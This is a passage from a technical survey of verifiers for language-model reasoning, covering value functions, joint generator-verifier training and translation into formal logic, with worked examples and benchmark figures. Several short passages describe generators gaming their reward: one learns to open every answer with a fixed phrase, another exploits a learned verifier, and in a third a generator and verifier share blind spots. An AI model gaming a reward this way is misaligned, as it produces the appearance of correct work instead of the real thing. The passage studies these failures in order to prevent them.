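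A reviewer may miss errors partly because it tends to accept an argument's framing. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, when critics wrongly endorsed an answer, 85% to 100% of their reviews adopted the answer's framing instead of checking it against the problem. A meta-verifier could accept a critique's framing in the same way, since it reads the alleged flaw before it examines the step.

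*ProofCouncil* (2026), an agent for open mathematical problems, shows that a critic can do better without having seen the earlier work. On one problem, a critic that had followed the work accepted seven intermediate versions of an incomplete proof, while a critic with no history rejected all of them. But on another problem, a critic accepted a proof that human referees later rejected, and on a third, a critic kept rejecting a proof that human referees judged correct apart from minor revisions.

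Human experts are still the best available standard, but an imperfect one. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators used a scale from 0 to 7 to mark 48 olympiad solutions containing planted errors. They agreed with each other more closely than any of 20 models agreed with the human marks, but they gave the same mark only 58% of the time. Labels from a single expert therefore introduce some error into the meta-verifier's training.

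A verifier can also make its critique easier to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include a witness, such as a counterexample, a failing test or two contradictory statements from the answer. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which rewrites proofs in a partly formal style, lets its checker dismiss an alleged gap only by quoting the passage of the original proof that fills it. A program can often test a counterexample, but deciding whether a quoted passage fills a gap takes mathematical judgement.

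## Value functions and verifiers trained together with the generator

Most of the verifiers described so far learn to judge work that already exists. A search over unfinished solutions has to answer another question, which is how likely each one is to end in a right answer. A value function is a model trained to predict this. Let $s$ be a problem together with the steps written so far, and let $\pi$ be the generator that will finish it. The value of $s$ is

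$$V^\pi(s) = \Pr(\text{final answer is right} \mid \pi \text{ continues from } s)$$

and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value once step $a$ has been added.

Whether a step is correct depends only on the problem and the steps before it, while its value also depends on the model that continues the solution. Monte Carlo labels estimate value. The wrong product in the pen problem had an estimated value of 3/8 because the generator often recomputed it. A correct step can have a value near zero if it starts an argument that the generator can't complete.

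### Q-learning in VerifierQ

A Monte Carlo estimate averages over whatever the generator does next, including its mistakes. Q-learning, a standard RL method, instead estimates what would follow from the best next step, so it can combine good steps from different recorded solutions.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2024), in *VerifierQ*, applied this to a verifier trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels. The usual Q-learning target adds the reward for the current step to the value of the best next one. With a reward of 1 for every correct step, this sum can exceed 1, but the verifier's score is a probability and cannot. They therefore halve the sum:

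$$Q^*(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right)$$

$R$ is 1 if the label marks the step correct and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the solution with the step added, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the best next step has a value of 0.6, the target is 0.80 for a correct step and 0.30 for a wrong one.

Because of the halving, the score is a weighted average of step labels rather than a chance of success. Expanding the formula gives the current step's label a weight of 0.5, the next one 0.25 and the one after that about 0.12, so labels more than a few steps ahead have little effect.

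No program can search every possible next step for the maximum, since even a 20-token step can take astronomically many forms. Qi and colleagues approximate it with a second network $V$, fitted to the recorded steps by a lopsided squared error:

$$L^\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q - V$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, the loss penalizes an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. If two equally common steps have values of 0.2 and 0.8, the best fit is 0.74 instead of the mean of 0.5.

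Taking maxima also favours steps whose values the model has overestimated. In early trials, changing one critical token could give a wrong step a higher score than the correct one. The researchers therefore add a conservative term:

$$L_{\text{CQL}} = \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}\left[L^{\tau_1}(\hat Q - V)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L^{\tau_2}(Q - V)\right]\right)$$

$\hat Q$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q$, $\alpha$ is 1, $\tau_2$ is 0.9, and $\tau_1$ is 0.3 for GSM8K and 0.5 for MATH. The first expectation covers steps from the policy being evaluated, and the second covers steps in the data. Qi and colleagues say the term brings estimates close to the highest value that the data support. But if the two copies of $Q$ agree and the two sets of steps match, the term as written lowers $V$ whatever its starting value, so it is more conservative than they describe.

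VerifierQ was tested on one model with 1.1 billion parameters, choosing among up to 256 solutions. It selected better than an ordinary process verifier trained on the same labels, even when the ordinary verifier was trained for a second pass over the data. Q-learning without the conservative term did about as well as the ordinary verifier on GSM8K. It is unclear whether VerifierQ beat majority voting on MATH, because the paper states both that it did and that every method fell short of majority voting there. The best $\tau_1$ differed between the two benchmarks. A pass of training took about 10 hours instead of four.

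### The soft Bellman equation in OREO

OREO, the method in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, trains a generator and a value function together on a fixed set of solutions. The reward is nonzero only at the end and depends on whether the solution succeeded. The objective subtracts a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. For the best generator $\pi^*$ and its value function $V^*$, every token $a_t$ satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

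$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}) = r_t - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero before the end of the solution, so until then the equation relates each change in value to a change in probability. In one GSM8K solution, the generator wrote "Betty now has \$50 + \$30 = \$80", a mistake in that problem, and the predicted value dropped from 0.816 to 0.385. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the best generator's probability of writing that step would be $e^{-0.431/0.5}$, or 42%, of the reference model's.

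Training minimises the squared violation of this equation, summed from each token to the end of the solution. Unlike DPO, the method can learn from unpaired solutions and attribute errors to particular tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached 52.5% accuracy on MATH, compared with 47.5% for SFT, 49.2% for DPO and 50.3% for SFT on correct solutions sampled from the model. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, success in unfamiliar rooms rose from 67.2% with SFT to 79.1%. A variant that enforced the equation only over whole solutions did worse in mathematics, which supports the claim that attributing errors to particular tokens helps.

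DPO's log-ratios can also serve as an implicit value function. On the Betty step, this implicit value changed much less than the value from OREO's separate network, and in a harder MATH example it was higher for the wrong step. These are two selected cases, but they suggest why a developer might train a separate value network.

### Rewarding progress

A high value does not mean that the latest step was useful, because the solution may already have been promising. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore measure the change:

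$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

This is the advantage of step $a$, or its progress. The model $\mu$, called the prover, completes the solution both from just before the step and from just after it. The prover can be a different model from the generator. A process advantage verifier (PAV) learns to predict the advantage.

Suppose the problem is to count the ways to choose a committee of four from a club of 25, and the prover solves it 40% of the time when it starts from the beginning.

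| Step | Correct? | Prover's success rate after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| We need the number of ways to choose 4 members from 25 | Yes | 40% | 0 |
| This is 25! / (4! × 21!) | Yes | 70% | +0.30 |
| This equals 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 / 4 | No | 10% | −0.60 |

A verifier of correctness would accept both of the first two steps. A reward equal to the value would give the first step 0.40 for restating the question, while a reward for progress would give it zero. When Setlur and colleagues added the prover's value to the generator's reward, the generator learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never recovered.

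The generator can't usefully act as its own prover during RL. An ordinary policy-gradient update already weights each step by how much it changes the generator's chance of success, so adding that quantity again has no new effect. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds from almost any partial solution, so no step appears to make progress.

Setlur and colleagues often used a best-of-$K$ version of the generator as the prover. If the generator succeeds with probability $q$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. If a step raises $q$ from 5% to 15%, its progress is 0.10 under the generator itself, 0.29 under the prover with $K=4$, and 0.19 with $K=32$. If a step raises $q$ from 40% to 70%, its progress is 0.12 with $K=4$ and almost zero with $K=32$. In their search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, $K=4$ worked best.

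Their search scores candidates by $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$, the generator's value plus the prover's progress weighted by $\alpha$. On MATH, beam search with this score was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome verifier. Because that comparison changes both the search method and the verifier, a better test of the progress term is beam search with values alone, which needed about eight times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

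Progress rewards also helped in RL. Training with them made Gemma generators with 2 and 9 billion parameters more than 7% more accurate than training with outcome rewards alone, and took about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The generator surpassed the provers within a few updates, but the PAVs trained on those provers kept helping without being updated. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked better even for the larger generator.

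### A verifier that keeps up with the generator

The argument for joint training is that a verifier trained on an early generator's solutions may not recognise the subtler mistakes of a later one. To address this, V-STaR collected new solutions in rounds, and DeepSeekMath-V2 alternated between improving the generator and improving the verifier.

*RL Tango* (2025) alternates much more often, with one verifier update for every three generator updates. Both models train with GRPO. The generator starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is weaker at mathematics. The verifier writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. It gets a reward for a correct verdict and a smaller one for following the format. Its training uses no step-level labels.

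The generator's reward has two parts. The first is 1 for a correct final answer. The second scores the steps: in a solution with $K$ steps, the generator gets $1/K$ for each step the verifier accepts and $-1/K$ for each step it rejects. The weight on the step score starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001 to reduce the risk that the generator learns to exploit the verifier.

Early in training, most of the generator's solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to reject everything. The researchers corrected this by giving more weight to verdicts on whichever solutions were rarer, correct or incorrect. They also trained the verifier for 40 steps before using it.

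After 200 generator updates, *RL Tango* averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO using only final answers. On four sets of tasks outside mathematics, it averaged 61.1%, compared with 57.6%. The doubling on AIME 2025, from 10% to 20%, is a difference of three problems. On MATH, *RL Tango* matched GRPO's 200-update accuracy after only 60 generator updates, but each update also required the verifier to write a check of every solution.

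The verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 42.1 for the best other process verifier of similar size in the paper. It was weaker on the two easier parts and much stronger on the two harder ones. TIPS later scored far higher with a newer, smaller model and a fixed set of solutions, so a strong verifier doesn't require joint training.

### One model that solves and checks

Running two models takes extra memory, so other methods train one model for both jobs. In Sareen and colleagues' method, RL^V, each solution sampled during RL is used twice. Its correctness supplies the usual reward, and it also becomes a training example for answering whether the solution is correct. The objective is

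$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{verify}}$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{verify}}$ is the log-probability of the right token, Yes or No. The model writes no critique, so checking costs little. The researchers balance the two classes by repeating examples from the smaller one.

"Putting the Value Back in RL" reports that RL^V improves accuracy on MATH by over 20% with parallel sampling, but this apparently includes the benefit of sampling itself. RL^V was 4% more accurate than an RL model that judged its own solutions without verification training, when both sampled 512 solutions per problem. It also reached the same accuracy with up to 32 times less compute.

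The balance between solving and verification depended on the RL algorithm. With GRPO, raising $\lambda$ increased verification accuracy from about 50% to 80%, but solving accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. With Leave-One-Out PPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average of the others, solving was best at $\lambda = 1$, where verification was also strong. The value function from a model trained with ordinary PPO also helped to select solutions when used as a verifier, but less than RL^V did.

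*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to attempt a problem, check the attempt, and try again if the check rejects it, all within one answer. The model first learns this pattern by SFT on sequences of up to four attempts, with longer sequences for harder problems. The failed attempts come from the model itself, and the loss covers only the checks and the final correct attempt.

RL then improves both skills. One version rewards only the final answer. A second version gives each attempt 1 if it is correct and −1 if not, and scores each check the same way on whether it judged the attempt correctly. It then compares each reward with the average reward for attempts or checks that followed the same history of successes and failures. The second version helped most with intermediate checks, while rewarding only the final answer worked better for stronger base models.

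*S²R* raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 81.6% on 500 MATH problems. The 51.0% is for the base model before any of this training, so the 30-point gain is weak evidence about the effect of self-checking. In the closest comparison, SFT on the same number of reasoning texts from QwQ-32B-Preview reached 80.2%. *S²R* scored 1.4 points higher, but it also used 10,000 problems for RL.

*ReVISE* (2025) trains a model in stages to check its first attempt and, if the check fails, to write a marker that starts a revision. Revising gave higher accuracy than either stopping at the marker or discarding the attempt and sampling a new one, which suggests that the model made use of its first attempt. However, the new attempts used random sampling while the revisions used the most likely tokens, which may have favoured revision.

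### Whether joint training beats a fixed generator

The survey by V and colleagues includes the hypothesis that joint training is better. Most of the headline results don't test this hypothesis, because the baselines differ from the jointly trained systems in more than whether both models keep learning.

| Experiment | Baseline | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| *RL Tango*, mathematics | GRPO without a verifier | Adding step rewards from a trained verifier |
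| *RL Tango*, letter task | One of the two models frozen | Joint training |
| RL^V | Separate verifier trained on data from the same RL run | Sharing one model |
| *S²R* | SFT on a stronger model's reasoning | Learning to self-check instead of imitating |
| *ReVISE* | A fresh attempt after a failed check | Revising instead of starting over |
| PAV | RL with outcome rewards only | Adding progress rewards from a frozen verifier |

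Only the last-letter experiment in *RL Tango* isolates the effect of joint training. It used a generator and a verifier, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on the task of joining the last letters of a list of words, where a program can label every step. With the generator frozen, the verifier improved at first and then plateaued. With the verifier frozen, the generator made no progress for 20 updates and finished below one trained with plain GRPO. Training both together produced the best generator and the best verifier.

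This supports the hypothesis, but on a very simple task. The frozen verifier was also poor, because it had only brief SFT to learn the format. Setlur and colleagues show that a well-trained verifier can help when frozen, though they expected updating the prover to help more and could not test this. The verifier scores in the letter task are also hard to compare, because the test solutions apparently came from whichever generator was current, so the jointly trained verifier and the one with a frozen generator were tested on different solutions.

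In RL^V, a separate verifier trained on solutions saved from the same RL run was about as accurate as the one trained jointly with the generator, so sharing a model saved memory but didn't improve verification. The saved solutions came from a generator that was improving, however, so the comparison doesn't show how well a verifier would do with solutions from a fixed generator. V-STaR's gain from spreading its sampling over several rounds is probably better evidence that new solutions help, and it didn't require training both models at the same time.

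### Shared blind spots

Training the two models together may also give them the same weaknesses. *RL Tango* rewards the generator for steps that the verifier accepts, and rewards the verifier only for its verdict. Checking the final answer corrects both models when an error changes that answer. But if a bad argument still reaches the right answer, the generator gets full credit for the outcome and the verifier gets credit for accepting the argument. Both can then learn to treat the argument as sound.

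In one example from *RL Tango*, the generator and the verifier both confuse $n$ with $\log n$. The problem is to find how many integers $n$ make the square root of $(\log n^2 - (\log n)^2)/(\log n - 3)$ a real number. The answer is 901 (1 and the integers from 100 to 999). The generator studied ranges of $\log n$, then treated the range from 0 to 1 as a range of $n$, and answered 1,000. The verifier correctly rejected this solution, but it made the same mistake when it objected that an integer can't lie between 0 and 1, and it wrongly excluded $n = 1$. Rewarding the verifier for its correct verdict would also reinforce these errors.

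The risk is more direct when one model both generates and checks answers. Ma and colleagues found that existing models usually check an answer by solving the problem again. If a model misreads a problem the same way in 90% of its attempts, such a check accepts the misread answer 90% of the time, and the model then stops. Ma and colleagues instead collected checks that test an answer without solving the problem again. These checks may expose some mistakes that a second attempt would repeat, but the same model still has to recognise them.

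*RL Tango* argues that sampling the verifier's judgements makes the verifier harder to exploit, because the generator can't rely on a fixed score. But sampling doesn't help with an error that nearly every sampled judgement accepts.

A direct test would compare how often a verifier accepts wrong solutions from its own generator and equally convincing wrong solutions from an unrelated model. Sareen and colleagues came closest to this when they applied the RL^V verifier to solutions from the original base model. Weighted voting was 5% more accurate than majority voting, even though the base model solved only 34.1% of problems in one attempt, compared with 58.6% after RL. The verifier therefore still helped with an older generator's errors. But it was trained from that base model, so the two could still make the same mistakes.

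## Translating solutions into programs and formal logic

A generator and a neural verifier can learn to accept the same bad argument. A symbolic verifier avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules of arithmetic or logic, and V and colleagues write that such verifiers "offer formal guarantees". The guarantees cover only the formal text that the verifier receives, which a language model usually has to write.

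Developers use formal tools in three ways. They have a model translate a solution into code or logic and check the result at test time, they train a model to write such translations, or they use the tools to label steps in advance and train an ordinary neural verifier on the labels.

### How a translation goes wrong

A 40-litre tank fills at 3 litres a minute and drains at 1 litre a minute, and the question is how long it takes to fill. A candidate solution omits the drain, divides 40 by 3 and gets 13.3 minutes. If a model translates this solution into code, the program computes 40/3 and confirms the wrong answer, because it tests only the arithmetic, which is correct.

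Code written from the problem computes 40/(3 − 1) = 20, which exposes the error. But writing the code means solving the problem a second time, and the model may omit the drain again. Another option is to translate the problem into a condition, (3 − 1)t = 40, and substitute the candidate's answer. After 13.3 minutes the tank holds only 26.7 litres, so the answer fails. This avoids solving the problem again, but the model must still interpret the problem correctly.

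Code can also depart from sound reasoning. Li, Xu and Guo (2025) give an example from GSM8K in *Reasoning-as-Logic-Units*. John has 13 Lego sets and plans to sell all his toys. He sells sets at \$15 each, buys eight video games at \$20 each and has \$5 left. He must have earned \$165, so he sold 11 sets and still has two. Llama 3.3's written plan included the correct step of adding what he spent to what he had left, but its code treated all 13 sets as sold and calculated that none remained. Selling all 13 would have left him with \$35 instead of \$5, but the code did not compare the two figures, so it would have run without an error.

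### Language models in place of a solver

Several methods in the survey's symbolic category do not run a solver on the reasoning. For example, *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Natural Programs, which are numbered English sentences. The model first lists the facts in the question as premises. Each step of the solution must cite the premises and earlier steps it uses. To check a step, a language model reads only that step and the statements it cites, and answers yes or no.

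The researchers suspected that irrelevant text distracts the checker. When GPT-3.5-turbo judged whole solutions at once, it accepted 97% of the valid ones but rejected only 7% of the flawed ones. When it checked Natural Programs step by step, it accepted 85% and rejected 54%, which raised average accuracy from 52% to 69%. Accuracy was 57% when the checker read all the premises and 53% when the prompt left out a worked example of checking, so limiting the premises explains only part of the gain.

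This didn't help select answers. Ling and colleagues sampled ten solutions per problem, discarded any with a rejected step and took a vote among the rest. The final answers were slightly less accurate than with voting alone, partly because the checker also rejects solutions that reach the right answer but cite their premises incorrectly. In one problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The solution correctly computed 0.46 inches for April but cited only the second fact as its premise, so the checker rejected it.

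The checker also missed errors in reading the problem. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her parents give her more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has. ChatGPT converted the quarters into 250 pennies and started from 267. The calculation is valid if "pennies" means cents, and the checker accepted it. A real solver would also have accepted 10 × 25 + 17 = 267.

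The main method involves no training, but in a side experiment Ling and colleagues fine-tuned two Vicuna models on 2,000 reasoning steps labeled by GPT-3.5-turbo. The data combined steps labeled valid from solutions with correct answers and steps labeled invalid from solutions with wrong answers. Accuracy at judging reasoning rose from 54% to 61% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 57% to 66% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Much of the change came from greater strictness. The smaller model's rejection rate for flawed reasoning rose from 19% to 69%, while its acceptance rate for valid reasoning fell from 89% to 53%. This is SFT on another model's judgments of English text, although the survey classifies it as symbolic supervision.

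SymbCoT writes its steps in first-order logic, which has symbols for phrases such as "for all" and "there exists". It uses a language model instead of a solver to make the deductions, and the model also checks the deductions and the translation into logic. The method relies on prompting and involves no training.

LMLP has a language model write facts and logic rules over a knowledge base, a store of known facts. To show that Ana is Carl's grandmother, for example, the model might cite the facts that Ana is Bea's mother and Bea is Carl's mother, along with a rule that connects them. A program can look up the cited facts, but the language model, rather than a logic-programming engine, chooses the steps. The model learns the format from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

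Symbols can improve a model's reasoning even when no solver processes them. In *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025) added symbols to the example solutions in a prompt, which gave higher accuracy than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on three of four logic benchmarks. So higher accuracy from a method like SymbCoT is not evidence that its deductions are formally sound.

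RaLU, the method in *Reasoning-as-Logic-Units*, also works by prompting alone, although V and colleagues describe it as training a verifier. A language model writes a program for the problem. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, splits the program into units at its branches, loops and function boundaries. The same model then judges each unit, explains what it does and rewrites it if it seems wrong, up to three times. Finally, the model writes a solution with the reviewed units in its context.

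Such rewriting can do harm as well as good. Let $p$ be the chance that a unit is right, $\alpha$ the chance that the model accepts a right unit, $\beta$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one, and $\gamma$ the chance that a rewritten unit is right. After one round, the chance that the unit is right becomes

$$p' = \alpha p + \gamma\left[(1-\alpha)p + \beta(1-p)\right]$$

(The paper prints $1-\beta$ in place of $\beta$, apparently by mistake.) Li and colleagues point out that $p'$ exceeds $p$ only if $\gamma$ is larger than the share of rejected units that were already right. Suppose 90 of 100 units are right, and the model rejects 10% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. It then rejects nine right units and six wrong ones, so rewriting increases the number of right units only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time.

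RaLU beat the best competing prompting method in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark that Li and colleagues tested, though often by a point or less. With DeepSeek-V3, RaLU scored 97.1% on GSM8K, compared with 96.8% for the best competitor. The largest gain was on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark with extra tests, where RaLU raised Llama 3.3's score from 67.1% to 76.8%. Replacing the program units with steps in plain English lowered scores by 5.5% in mathematics and 4.4% in programming. Dividing a review into units of code therefore seems to help, even if the reviewer never runs the code.

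### Running a solver on the translation

*Logic-LM* (2023) uses a language model to translate a logic problem into symbols and a deterministic solver to derive the answer. If the solver returns an error message, the model uses it to revise the translation. The solver's conclusion always follows from the translated premises, but those premises may not match the original problem. The method improved on chain-of-thought prompting by 18.4% on average.

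Later tests were less favourable. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) found chain-of-thought prompting more accurate than the solver-based methods it tested. Two translation errors were especially common with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was using a predicate with the wrong number of arguments, as when "Likes" takes two names in one formula and one in another. The other was using a symbol that the solver couldn't parse.

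A solver can report both kinds of error, so they leave some problems unsolved but don't make the system accept wrong answers. Unfaithful translations that parse correctly are more dangerous. A formula for "only cats are animals" is as well formed as one for "all cats are animals", and a solver will draw valid conclusions from either.

### Training a model to write the translation

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Evolution*, trained models to write better symbolic solutions with a method called ENVISIONS. For each problem, the model writes five candidates. The system runs them in Python for mathematics, in the logic engine Pyke for logic, or in the Chrome browser for web tasks, and compares the result with the known answer. The model then revises each candidate and the system tests it again. Let $x$ be the problem, $a^+$ a solution that gave the right result and $a^-$ one that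 didn't. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log p(a^+\mid x) \;-\; \sum \log p(a^+\mid x, a^-)$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on successes. The second trains the model to write a correct solution when its prompt contains a failed one, which uses the failures without DPO. Each round restarts training from the original model with the enlarged collection of solutions.

The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks for Llama 2 models.

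| Training | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with examples in the prompt | 25.7% | 38.6% |
| SFT on GPT-4's correct solutions | 52.5% | 56.5% |
| Repeated SFT and DPO on own solutions | 54.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeated SFT on own correct solutions | 55.9% | 60.6% |
| ENVISIONS without the second loss term | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| ENVISIONS | 58.7% | 63.6% |

An interpreter or engine runs each program, but the useful training signal comes from the known answer. In the tank problem, a program that prints 13.3 fails because the answer is 20. A wrong program that happens to print 20 earns the same reward as a correct one, and such accidental matches are most likely on logic questions with only two or three possible answers. At test time there is no known answer, so the program's output becomes the system's answer without being checked. ENVISIONS therefore trains a generator. Its programs could verify another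 model's solution only by solving the problem independently and comparing answers.

The logic results give a rough idea of how often translation fails. On ProofWriter, which supplies the facts and rules in each problem, the trained models answered 52.8% and 54.8% correctly. Pyke applies rules exactly, so broken or unfaithful translations probably caused most of the errors. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, and current models should do much better.

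Formal checking of the output doesn't prevent overfitting either. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model by RL with rewards from the verifier for Dafny, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program meets a written specification. On held-out tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.581 and fell to 0.539 by the final checkpoint, even though the training reward was higher there, at 0.752. The specification is also a translation, and if it leaves out part of the problem, such as the drain, a program that ignores that part can satisfy it.

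*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) moves the checks to individual steps. It derives them from the declared types of a program's building blocks, so it needs no step labels, and argues that a learned process verifier is easier to game. But a type check covers only the form of a result. For example, it could confirm that a step returns a number of minutes, but it would accept both 13.3 and 20.

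### Labelling steps with Z3 and Isabelle

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses formal tools only to prepare training data. Its method, FOVER, has a model write formal solutions to formally stated problems, then uses the solver Z3 or the proof assistant Isabelle to label every step.

Suppose the given facts are $A$, $A \to B$ and $B \to C$, and the task is to prove $C$. A solution first derives $B$ from $A$ and $A \to B$. It then derives $C$ from $B$ and $A \to B$, citing the wrong rule. For each step, the solver tests whether the cited premises can be true while the conclusion is false:

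$$\text{Step 1: } (A\to B)\wedge A\wedge \neg B \qquad\qquad \text{Step 2: } B\wedge (A\to B)\wedge \neg C$$

Step 1 is correct because the first combination is impossible, but step 2 is wrong because the second is possible. The solution's conclusion is still true, so a label based on the final answer would not have revealed the error.

Isabelle normally stops at the first mistake in a proof. To get a label for every step, Kamoi and colleagues put the command "sorry", which tells Isabelle to accept a claim without proof, after all steps except the one being tested. They therefore labeled each step on the assumption that the others were right. This method can fail to catch a solution that assumes what it is supposed to prove, since every step may still be valid. They avoided the problem by leaving out logic tasks that involve assumptions, such as proofs by contradiction.

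The dataset has 20,000 logic steps and 20,000 steps from proofs about grade-school word problems, and half the steps in each part are labelled as errors. Z3 labelled all the logic data in under ten minutes, and Isabelle took about three seconds per step. Neither needed a GPU.

Translation errors do less damage here because the labels apply only to the formal text. In one training example, a model had translated a word problem about ages into a statement that adds "2010 − 2022 + 2005" to a man's current age, which makes no sense as a reading of the problem. Isabelle accepted the step that copied this expression, because it followed from the stated assumptions, and rejected the next step, which replaced the expression with 83. Despite the mistranslation, both steps are correctly labeled examples of valid and invalid inference.

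The drawback is that the verifier trains on formal text but then has to judge English. Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the usual cross-entropy loss to output "correct" or "incorrect" for each step. At test time, the verifier runs without Z3 or Isabelle. The table compares it with the same model before training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The other rows give accuracy when choosing among seven solutions, and asterisks mark statistically significant gains.

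| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in ProcessBench (AUROC) | 67.4 → 77.3* | 75.9 → 85.8* |
| Mathematics, four benchmarks | 53.0 → 54.7* | 64.8 → 66.2* |
| Logic in English, two benchmarks | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, two benchmarks | 47.8 → 55.6* | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Exam questions without mathematics | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |
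| Time, tracking and sorting puzzles | 74.0 → 80.0* | 69.7 → 70.7 |

Training on formal steps clearly helped both models recognise bad steps in English mathematics. As with other process verifiers, their ability to choose answers improved much less. V and colleagues say that FOVER generalises strongly to unfamiliar tasks, but this is true mainly of the Llama model, and even that model got worse on the exam questions. None of Qwen's gains on unfamiliar tasks was significant. Both verifiers were still competitive with process verifiers trained from the same base models on human or Monte Carlo labels, which cost far more to produce.

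Formal labels may also make a verifier too strict. In one solution, a step divided 245 by 45 and rounded the result to 5.44, which was accurate enough for the problem. The Llama model scored the step 1.00 before training and 0.68 after. Kamoi and colleagues ranked solutions by their lowest step score in best-of-N, which penalises the whole solution for such a step.

*Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) trained a verifier on feedback from the compiler for Lean, another proof language, and labelled steps by the location of the first error. It did so before FOVER, which Kamoi and colleagues call the first work to train reward models on the output of formal tools. FOVER's newer result is the transfer from formal to informal reasoning. This result is empirical, and *VeriBound* (2026) notes that FOVER comes with no theoretical analysis of why or how far it should generalise.

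### Between English and Lean

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* uses the structure of a formal proof but keeps the sentences in English, much as Natural Programs do for short solutions. A language model rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. Modules cannot cite one another in a circle. The model checks each module assuming that the modules it cites are correct, and another model call decides which reported errors matter. The method uses existing models without fine-tuning and does not run a solver.

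In one olympiad proof, an early lemma shows that a set can't contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma misuses this result to conclude that all the nonzero members have the same sign, which is false for {1, −2}. The rewritten module places the earlier result next to this argument, and the checker found the error.

Expert referees had identified 24 errors in 16 proofs of research-level problems. GPT-5.5 found 66% of them after rewriting the proofs and 54% when it read the originals, with almost the same share of false reports. The method did less well on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. A smaller model missed about 40% of the known errors, even with eight runs per paper.

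The rewriting may fill a gap in the original proof or add a new mistake. To limit this, the same language model compares the two versions and repairs any differences, so the safeguard depends on the model detecting its own changes. Without the comparison, error-finding on competition proofs was worse, but still better than with no rewriting.

A full translation into Lean would guarantee that the argument is valid, because Lean checks it. A person would then have to check only that the theorem and its definitions mean what they should. Translation is harder when Lean's libraries lack concepts that the proof uses, and the paper describes these libraries as far from complete for modern research mathematics.

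This settles whether a theorem is true, which may be all a user wants, but not whether a particular English proof was sound, because the translator may have repaired the proof while translating it. A verifier that grades candidate proofs, or supplies the reward for training a generator, could then give full credit to a flawed argument.

### How far the guarantees extend

| Method | What judges the solution at test time | What the developers train | What is certain |
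|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Programs | Language model | Nothing, except in the side experiment | Nothing |
| SymbCoT | Language model | Nothing | Nothing |
| LMLP | Language model, with stored facts | Nothing | At most, that the cited facts are in the store |
| RaLU | Language model | Nothing | Nothing |
| *Logic-LM* | Logic solver | Nothing | The answer follows from the translated premises |
| ENVISIONS | Nothing; Python, Pyke or Chrome runs the solution | The model that writes solutions | The output is what the program produces |
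| FOVER | Neural verifier | The verifier | Each training label is right about its formal step |
| Pseudo-Formalization | Language model | Nothing | Nothing |

Methods with a guarantee also apply to fewer kinds of problems. Ling and colleagues chose English because program code is poorly suited to moral reasoning or to words such as "likely". FOVER's word problems are at GSM8K level, which kept the checking simple.

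Even where a solver applies and its check is exact, it is an unreliable verifier if the translation is inexact. Suppose 30 of 100 candidate solutions are right. Translation fails for nine of these, and the solver accepts the other 21. It also accepts 15% of the 70 wrong solutions, because their translations repeat a misreading of the problem. About 67% of the accepted solutions are then right, almost the same as for the neural verifier in the opening example, even though the solver itself makes no mistakes. Fixing the nine failed translations would raise the figure to 74%. Reducing the share of wrong solutions accepted from 15% to 5% would instead raise it to 86%, so effort would be better spent comparing translations with the original problem than making every translation parse.

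## Learning to write tests and call tools

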